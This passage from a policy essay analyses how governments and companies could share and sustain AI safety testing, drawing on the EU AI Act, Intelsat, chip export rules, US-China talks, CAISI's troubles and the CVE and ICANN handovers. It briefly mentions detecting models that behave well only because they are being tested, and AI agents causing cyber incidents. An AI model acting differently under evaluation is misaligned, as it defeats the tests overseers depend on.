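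The meetings also carry a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to "pace" AI development. If competitors agreed to hold back any model that failed a shared test, they would strengthen the plaintiffs' case. A law requiring the test would remove much of this risk, but the Accord says only that it "may make sense" over time to turn its steps into laws or regulations.

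There is a little evidence that the Accord has changed what companies do. OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with outside evaluators, but both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to bring in evaluators before the signing. The first two layers required even less change, because many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring points out. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, which agreed to CAISI's tests in May, or any Chinese company. The Accord is also written in the name of companies that deploy frontier models, a much larger group than those that train them, and nobody yet knows whether the deployers will follow it.

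### Legal duties in Illinois, California and Europe

A legal duty affects the other term of the inequality, P. Several American states now require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. In October 2026 California's governor signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. The two states' laws complement each other fairly well, since Illinois creates demand for auditors and California offers a way to check their competence. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management and third-party evaluation nationwide.

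The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

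These rules cover American companies because they apply to any model on the European market. They also give shared tests a legal basis that the White House Accord does not provide. If testers in several countries came to treat one method as the state of the art, a developer that ignored it would have to explain why to the Commission. But a company can instead keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Staying out means losing many customers, so it is probably more attractive for a single product than for a whole line of models.

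Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Most of the leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, which requires much less detailed work than the Code, as the inequality would predict. Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge whether they have made any developer test more carefully.

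### Intelsat

No government can fine another for refusing a safety test, so states need other reasons to join. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US led Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, and persuaded its allies to share ownership.

By the spring of 1961, the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the US was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a worldwide satellite system. American officials hoped the system would spread American culture in developing countries and help keep them from becoming communist.

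They also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the US. AT&T planned a network of satellites in medium orbits that would have needed expensive ground stations. Most of the international calls went to Europe, so AT&T had little reason to cover poorer countries. The government preferred satellites in high orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, because these could serve simple ground stations over wide areas.

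In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global communications satellite system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The US then negotiated with a small group of allies. It kept the talks out of the United Nations because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that developing countries would insist on one vote per nation. In 1964 the US, the European allies, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that made COMSAT the system's manager.

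Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they got satellite links, a return on their investment, free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment if their firms were competitive on price and quality.

A member's vote matched its share of the investment, and that share depended on how much it was likely to use the system. The founders estimated this from telephone traffic. They counted long domestic calls as well as international ones, which favoured the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. As new members joined, the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, so the US was sure of at least 50.5%. (A 17% reduction from 60.1%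 would actually leave 49.9%, so the starting figure was probably closer to 61%.)

This majority gave the US a veto but not full control. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5%, so the US needed the support of at least one European member. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay the US on these matters but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

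European governments had considered threatening to build their own system but realised they lacked the technology, so their O in the inequality was close to zero. They accepted American control in return for access, some influence and a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected them to be in a stronger position. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, when the new negotiations began.

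Under the final agreements, which took effect in 1973, COMSAT gave up management of the system over a transition period ending in 1979. The American vote could no longer exceed 40%, however much the US used the satellites. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. As their alternatives to the system improved, the allies got better terms without having to leave.

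Forethought concludes that the US can gain more from a shared project than from acting alone, and that weighted voting with supermajority requirements can give allies real influence while the US keeps primary control. It recommends starting with a few allies and an interim agreement. However, its proposal is for an international project to build AGI rather than test models, and it doesn't claim that such a project would be a good idea. It also notes that the US depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for AI chips, whereas it needed no foreign technology for satellites. Today's allies could therefore hold out for better terms than the Europeans did in 1964.

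Intelsat could exclude anyone who didn't join. Because anyone can use published methods, a similar body for safety tests would have to offer its members something more, such as secret question sets or early results on unreleased models. It would also need a different basis for voting. If votes were based on the number of models each country's developers submitted, the US would again start with a large share. A supermajority rule for approving new question sets would then be important, because it would let US allies block a test that favoured American companies.

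### Chips and the conditions on them

The US already controls access to the advanced chips that most governments want, and Chips for Peace would make that access depend on safety rules. The closest the US has come to this was the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. A few close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy them. Each country in the large middle group could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the US.

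Data centre companies could exceed these limits if they met strict security standards and reporting rules, and American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The rule also restricted where companies could store the parameters of the most powerful models. These conditions were all meant to stop theft, smuggling and the movement of computing power abroad, and none of them required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

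The US AI diffusion rule offered foreign governments more chips in exchange for changes in their companies' behaviour, and Washington could have made safety testing one of those changes. Whether governments would have accepted cannot be known, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. India and Israel had already complained about being left out of the favoured group. Carnegie criticised the rule for not mentioning that a country might move to a higher tier, which weakened the incentive to cooperate. It also doubted that American officials could negotiate dozens of separate agreements, since they had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

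The Commerce Department formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026 and replaced part of it with narrower controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new controls require a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and a centre that starts serving such a company after buying the chips needs permission at that point.

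The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, says it is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries. BIS (2026) refers to technology that others might exploit "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". The rule now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls, but the published criteria don't include whether it tests AI models. Singapore is on the list even though it helped lead the International Network's joint test of AI agents.

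Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports has a similar gap, because it doesn't make a sale depend on the buyer using an American safety test. The order aims to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, according to George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025). It asks companies to offer chips, models and applications as complete packages, with measures to keep them secure. A package might also include an American safety test.

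Pax Silica, an American-led coalition, is meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and software. Its founding signatories include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. CEPA finds the criteria for joining unclear and the members' commitments vague, and it describes no commitment on testing or AI safety. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which the chip supply depends on most, took part only as guests, while Canada and the European Union were absent. CEPA suspects that agreement with American foreign policy mattered more than industrial strength. Singapore is subject to the new licences despite its membership, so countries have reason to doubt how much they gain by cooperating.

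The US has even relaxed its chip controls for China, its main rival, without asking for any safety measures. It allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, complains that the US expects its partners to coordinate their export controls while it makes exceptions for itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 the best chip China could still buy under licence. He said there had been few orders because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Even so, if Chinese companies are reluctant to buy the H200 now, they would be more reluctant if it came with American safety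 inspections.

In all these cases, the US used its chips to obtain security, sales, diplomatic support or money. It could add a safety condition fairly easily where it already reviews licences one by one. Officials could, for example, favour a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil that lets a recognised institute test any frontier model trained there. The new customer checks would also help them find out who is using large amounts of computing power. But each extra demand raises C, and a government that already resents the licence may consider Chinese chips more seriously.

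### Sharing the benefits

Benefit sharing would raise A instead. It matters most for countries that have no frontier developers and little use for a test of unreleased models but would like cheaper access to the models. Forethought expects the gains from AGI to be so large that even a small share would be very valuable, which could make agreement easier. It suggests giving a small group of founding members full access to the technology and a larger group more limited access.

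Forethought also proposes sharing some of the gains with countries that don't join, so that members don't come to dominate them. That is a good reason, but sharing with non-members works against attracting members. In the invented example above, a country stayed out because it would get 110 by joining and 120 by staying out. Another 15 for members only would bring it in, but giving every country the same 15 would change nothing, because it would receive the money either way. In 2020, O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. These payments wouldn't attract members either unless the companies tied them to safety rules.

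A mixture might work better, with a basic share for everyone and a larger one for countries that accept common tests. The US would then have to make the larger share competitive with what others offer. In November 2025 Xi Jinping promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. If the organization delivers useful models or training without strict conditions, it will raise O for the countries that American benefit sharing is meant to attract. But it may not deliver much. Dawn quotes a South Korean trade expert who thinks few countries believe in a new trade order that leaves out the United States.

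### Would China accept American tests?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the US and China. In September they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and announced that they would take place by November.

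Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Each government would still test its own models. Neither has proposed that one country examine the other's models before release.

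China has its own testing institutes, so an American test would tell it little about its models that it couldn't find out itself, and A is small. P is also small, because the US isn't offering to lift chip controls in return for testing. D would be very large, because a Chinese developer would be giving an unreleased model to a government that wants its own companies to win, and CAISI works with the NSA. On the day of the September accord, Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", which gives China more reason to keep its secrets. China can instead carry on as it does now, with its own tests, its own rules and a growing chip industry.

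The exchange of methods has a much better chance. Chinese testers would benefit from learning how Americans detect when a model is behaving well only because it is being tested, and the Americans would lose little by explaining it. Both countries also worry about criminals and terrorists using AI systems. During the May summit, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, suggested that keeping chip exports out of these talks might improve the atmosphere. This is probably right, but excluding them would also prevent the US from using chips to obtain safety commitments from China.

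New US chip controls took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. The two leaders nevertheless agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to Bessent. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, as reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Neither statement commits either country to a particular test.

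The incident channel is the most concrete part of the dialogue, but the two governments may not have finished setting it up. Bessent did not say whether it was working when he described it on 10 November, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up.

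Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. This makes the voluntary American approach a problem abroad as well as at home. Some US states require developers to report critical incidents, but the June order and the White House Accord impose no such duty nationwide. If an American company did not report that its agent had broken into a Chinese network, Washington might not learn of it and so could not tell Beijing.

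## What happens when the provider weakens

Once ministries and developers rely on a shared test, they train staff on the provider's software, write the test's scores into their rules and stop building alternatives. This leaves them vulnerable if the provider loses its technical lead, its willingness to fund the test or its users' trust.

A provider without a technical lead can still supply good software and written standards, as Britain does with Inspect. But it learns of new dangers later, and its hardest test questions may be too easy for the best models. Losing the lead reduces participation more than it reduces supply. In the inequality for joining a scheme, as rival models and chips catch up, A (the value of access that only participants get) falls and O (the value of the best alternative) rises.

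When a provider becomes unwilling to maintain shared evaluations, supply declines before participation does. The leader in the earlier example dropped its test suite once maintaining it was no longer worthwhile. A real provider is more likely to keep the testing office open but underfund it. Participation may then hold up for a while because users don't notice that nobody has checked the test for months.

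A provider that loses trust may produce as much as before, but foreign governments discount the results or pay for their own evaluations. Trust probably also takes the longest to restore. Congress can restore a budget in one vote, but foreign governments still have a reason to be wary of the NSA because of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised twenty years ago.

### Britain could not, and America would not

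The Independent Institute quotes Kindleberger's history of the 1930s, in which Britain "could not act as a stabilizer" and the United States "would not". According to MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger*, the stabiliser's jobs included keeping markets open, lending in emergencies, lending abroad steadily, keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating national economic policies.

American lending to Europe fell sharply after 1928, when investors turned to the New York stock market, and in 1930 Congress raised tariffs. Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931. The rescue loans were too small and came too late, and the panic spread to Germany and then to London. Britain left the gold standard that September. A 1973 Kirkus review of Kindleberger's book summarises his view that the American and British governments put domestic interests first.

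His argument holds only if there is a job that only a very large actor can do, often within days, and no authority that could pool smaller contributions. Forty years after the book, a reassessment published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, stressed the second condition. Europe had no public authority for the whole continent, and no single government or central bank could lead. In *Golden Fetters* (1992), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen put more of the blame on the gold standard itself. He argued that its earlier success had rested on cooperation between central banks and not on Britain alone.

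Safety testing rarely meets the first condition, since a middle-sized state can afford it. The nearest equivalent to a bank panic would be the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which somebody would have to test within days to warn everyone else. Even the present provider, CAISI, doesn't work that fast. It took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, suggested that growing economic knowledge, as well as American leadership, may have helped governments handle the years after the Second World War better. Knowledge of how to test AI models would likewise outlast whoever paid for it, provided that somebody had published it.

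### After Hegemony

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that states can continue to cooperate after the dominant power declines. Keohane traced the idea to a talk by Kindleberger on transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their agreements. International institutions lower these costs, and states may maintain an existing institution even if they would never have been willing to create it.

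Suppose a testing body costs 60 to set up and 10 a year to run, and is worth 20 a year to its members after the founder has left. Over five years the members would gain 100, so they would keep the existing body running at a cost of 50, but they wouldn't set up and run a new one at a cost of 110.

The argument holds only if the remaining members still want much the same thing and, as in Snidal's small groups, notice when one of them stops contributing. The institution also has to be working before its founder weakens. In Keohane's example of oil, the results were uneven. Western countries set up the International Energy Agency in 1974, but it did little to stop them from bidding against one another for oil in 1979. It did better the following year, when war broke out between Iran and Iraq.

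In *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, DeLong says he thinks the US's ability to lead was rising when Keohane's book appeared in 1984, and did not fall below its 1970s level until 2016. If so, the institutions that Keohane studied had a strong backer throughout, and the decades after 1984 did not test his theory. DeLong is a fierce critic of President Trump, but one can accept this point without sharing his politics. The International Network is also weak evidence, because the US never left it.

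### The American centre since 2025

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute seemed unlikely to survive. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary staff, though officials had not settled the number. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) called the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported that the directors of both the institute and NIST had already left. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, warned that the layoffs would damage the government's expertise and probably delay Trump's own plans for AI.

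The dismissals that followed in March were much smaller. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) counted 73 at NIST, including 42 people hired under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. Neither number shows how many people the institute itself lost. It went on to complete dozens of evaluations under its new name, so "gutted" overstated the damage to its testing.

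The change of purpose in June 2025 had a more lasting effect. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the centre would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while still evaluating safety. Lutnick said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports.

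Oduro (2025) argues in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the centre moved away from its mission of developing safety science with academics and civil society by becoming industry's main contact. But she traces part of the problem to the Biden years, when the institute turned a planned working group on society and technology into one on safety and security. Some potential users had therefore lost confidence in it before Lutnick renamed it.

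The centre's leadership has been unstable in 2026 as well. Chris Fall resigned after a few months as director, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said the White House had asked officials at the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

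The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out in July, so the centre probably stopped publishing after that.

CAISI has been short of money throughout. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, while models grew enormously in number and ability. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a further $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That would bring this year's total to about $15 million and probably explains IFP's higher estimate. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". In Kindleberger's terms, the shortfall is a case of a provider that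 "would not" pay, rather than one that could not.

### Who filled the gaps

Washington also withheld its backing from the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks published in February 2026. The first edition had carried the Commerce Department's name. American officials commented on drafts of the second but declined to sign the final version, according to its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States gave no public reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that its advisory panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so signing would have committed Washington to very little.

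*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) went ahead without the leading state. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the panel. Britain's institute provided the secretariat. Because the report reviews published research, it lost some authority without the leading state but no obvious content.

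Testing unreleased models is harder to take over, but Britain has done much of it. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, the American centre. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but outsiders can't learn from those.

Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, while the Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times as large. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, and they differ mainly in whether they count the American loan. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts total government backing at £360 million.

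Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, has taken on a smaller part of the work. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. DualChem was Scale's first benchmark from a partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). So the centre's partners can still publish while the centre itself is publishing nothing.

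Nobody abroad can easily replace the American government's classified knowledge of nuclear weapons or its authority over American companies. The centre itself has little influence over how officials use that authority. Transformer reports that the centre tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the government took the model offline, but that its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

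### A lead of about four months

The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the American technical lead, because American companies make the best closed models and Chinese companies make most of the best open ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind. AISI now puts the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

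This measure can misstate the American lead. A Chinese company may keep its best model private, which would make the lead smaller than it appears. Open models may also do better on public benchmarks than in ordinary use, which would make the lead larger. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests this. Developers can also train open models on the answers of closed ones, so part of the open models' progress may depend on the leaders continuing to advance.

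Even eight months is a short lead for a provider that wants to attach safety conditions to access. Suppose a new American model is worth 10 units a month to a country until an equally good open model appears. If that takes a year, a country without access loses 120 units. If it takes four months, the country loses 40. A country that would have to spend 60 to meet the safety conditions would accept them in the first case. In the second, it would wait for the open model, which comes with no conditions.

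The gap also limits how long testing can take. If the government's voluntary 30-day review delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would take up a quarter of a four-month lead, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have taken up three-quarters. On these figures, some of the industry's resistance to the longer period makes sense. The gap also limits how much warning American tests give the rest of the world. A hospital network that learns of a dangerous new hacking ability in a closed American model may have only a few months to repair its systems before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

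Control over chips weakens less, because a country that downloads an open model still needs hardware to run it. But running a model takes much less hardware than training one, and older or Chinese chips may be enough. An American provider that loses its lead in models therefore loses most of its power over who uses existing models but keeps some power over who trains new ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

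A company's lead can affect its willingness to supply safety standards, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while a careless one is just as advanced, users move to the careless one and the world gets the dangerous model anyway. A developer that is well ahead can pause without losing the market. A company that reasons this way treats a pause as a weakest-link good.

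The clause works badly as a template for other companies, though. If every developer copied it, at most one could be required to pause at any time, and in a close race none would be. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a regulator can't easily check that judgement because it depends partly on what competitors have not yet released.

The change did not affect everything Anthropic offers. Its later promise to admit outside evaluators did not depend on Anthropic being ahead, and competitors can use Petri whatever happens to Anthropic, because Meridian Labs now runs it. Others can most safely rely on what a leading developer has already handed over. A promise about its future conduct is less reliable, because the race may make that promise hardest to keep just when others need it.

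### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified is a test of what happens when a company stops supporting a shared measure. The benchmark measures coding ability, not safety, although OpenAI also used it to help judge how far its models could work on their own. In the original SWE-bench, published in 2023 by a team led from Princeton, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a description of a bug. The model has to write a fix, and automated tests check whether it works.

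Many of those problems were vague or unfair, so OpenAI paid 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Competitors soon quoted their scores on it in their announcements, and CAISI used it too.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of 500 in the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote a correct repair every time could therefore have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so some of the highest scores partly reflected memorization.

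OpenAI recommended a successor, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that endorsement as well in July. Developers who had followed OpenAI's advice changed their main coding benchmark and were told within about five months not to rely on the new one either.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its reasons for abandoning its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A less careful provider might have let the scores keep rising. But human reviewers had approved all 500 problems, and it took a year and a half and much better models to reveal many of the faults. Anyone can still download the benchmark, and another group could repair it, but free access does not oblige anyone to maintain it.

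Errors like those in FrontierMath would do more harm in a safety test. If a regulator had written a passing score into law, it would have to enforce that score on a faulty test or suspend the rule until someone produced a new test.

### A day's notice for the CVE catalogue

Security teams around the world use the CVE catalogue to be sure they are talking about the same software flaw. Each flaw gets an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for "Log4Shell", which put a very large number of internet services at risk in 2021. The American nonprofit MITRE has run the catalogue since 1999, and the US government pays for it.

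On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its federal contract would run out the next day. MITRE expected a lapse to damage vulnerability databases, security products and the protection of critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. The catalogue never stopped, but its users had learned that a service they all relied on depended on one contract with one agency.

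Several board members responded quickly, announcing a nonprofit CVE Foundation on 16 April after about a year of preparing for such a moment. In May, the European Union opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been planning before the scare, and a Luxembourg centre launched a decentralised numbering system. Existing records were available to copy, and hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries were already assigning numbers within the system. Without MITRE, these organisations would have lost their coordinator but kept their data and skills.

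Having several replacements is also risky, because the catalogue is useful when everyone has the same name for a flaw. If three successors each number a flaw differently, a hospital may repair it under one name and miss a warning issued under another. In AI safety, independent tests of the same model can be useful, but using incompatible names for the same test or danger only causes confusion.

In February 2024, NIST fell far behind in adding severity ratings and other details to CVE entries in its National Vulnerability Database. The website stayed up and new entries kept appearing, but many lacked the details users needed to decide what to repair first. CISA began publishing some of the missing information that May. No contract had expired, so there was no single day on which users had to act.

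### Handing over internet names and numbers

The American government gave up its oversight of internet names and numbers in a more orderly way. The internet needs master lists so that each top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, has a single operator and no two networks use the same addresses. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, had kept these lists since 1998 under contract with the Commerce Department, which also approved changes to the list of top-level domains.

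In March 2014 the department announced that it meant to end this role and asked ICANN to organise a plan for replacing it. The replacement had to keep the system secure and open, meet the needs of its users and have their broad support. The department also ruled out handing control to other governments or an intergovernmental body. Engineers, companies, governments and civil society groups worked on the plan and delivered it in March 2016.

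Senator Ted Cruz and others argued that the handover would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. Four states sued to stop it, but a federal judge refused to intervene on 30 September, and the contract expired that night. Internet users noticed no change, and the same specialists continued to maintain the lists at a new ICANN affiliate. The system has now run without the contract for ten years.

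ICANN met all of Keohane's conditions. It already worked, its users wanted the same thing from it, and they could see at once if it failed. It also didn't need American money, since its funding comes from domain registration fees. Users also gained the power to remove ICANN's directors, reject its budget, and move the work on domain names to another operator if ICANN's affiliate does it badly.

AI testing would be harder to hand over than the internet's list of domains. A new keeper of that list could start with a copy of the old one, and would need no secret knowledge or permission from a company that fears bad publicity. A successor to CAISI would have to negotiate access to every new model and keep writing test questions. When Washington gave up its oversight of the domain list, ICANN, which manages it, also stayed in California, subject to American courts and sanctions. A foreign government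 that distrusts Washington might want more independence than that before relying on a similar body for safety tests.

### Planning for a provider's exit

An open licence is the easiest protection. If the provider can't revoke the right to copy and change its software, methods and retired questions, others can carry on after it leaves. This would work well for Inspect, which already has hundreds of contributors. An open licence doesn't help with secret questions, and SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can lose its value even when it is free and public. The licence also doesn't give the next provider access to models.

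Multi-year funding allows time for a handover. The internet handover took about two and a half years from announcement to completion. At the American centre's present annual budget of $10 million to $11 million, a reserve for the same period would be $25 million to $28 million, about as much as the administration has requested for 2027 alone. The centre's federal loan is a poor substitute because it has to be repaid. A reserve would have spared CVE users a frightening day. But a provider that controls the reserve can change its purpose, so a foundation or other member states should hold part of it.

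A law would give the American centre some of the same stability. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into statute and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The law would make it harder for a minister to close the centre or change its purpose, but it couldn't make foreign governments trust a centre whose senior staff report to the White House.

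Copies held elsewhere are easy for public material and risky for secret tests, since each extra holder may leak. Cryptographers have a partial answer in secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in 1979. The provider encrypts the test and gives copies of the encrypted file to several institutes. It then splits the key, a number s, by choosing two random numbers a and b and forming the curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx².

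Institute 1 receives f(1), institute 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key s, while two points are consistent with every possible key. In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one or two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If the key to the sealed test is split among five institutes so that any three can open it, the test survives the loss of any two. If each institute had a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, and all five held complete copies, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 9.6%. With a split key, a thief would need leaks from three institutes, and the chance of that is about 1 in 13,000. An institute could hold its share without ever seeing a question about pathogens. However, test questions age, and a sealed set that nobody has updated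 for two years may be useless even if it is secure. The provider would therefore have to deposit a new version each time it changed the test.

Naming a successor in advance would help testing continue, which copies alone can't do. UK AISI is the obvious candidate for much of the American centre's work, because it has the money, the staff and its own agreements with leading American developers. Developers could agree now that if one institute stopped testing, the other would get the same access on the same terms. Washington might deny a foreign institute access to some models and would certainly not share nuclear secrets, so UK AISI could replace only part of the American work. Naming a successor may also make it easier for a reluctant provider to leave, but that risk is tolerable where the alternative is losing the provider at a day's notice.

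The designated successor would need practice, so it could run one complete round of tests each year without the provider's help. This would reveal missing passwords, undocumented software and steps that only one employee understands. Intelsat's founders went further. Their first agreement, made while the United States was still dominant, provided for a later renegotiation.

All of these measures need a trigger. The CVE contract had an expiry date, but the American testing centre has lost directors, staff and the ability to publish without ever closing. An agreement could define the trigger as, for example, six months without a published evaluation or a year without a permanent director. The member states would have to settle on it before the provider declines, because a declining provider has an incentive to say that the problem is temporary.
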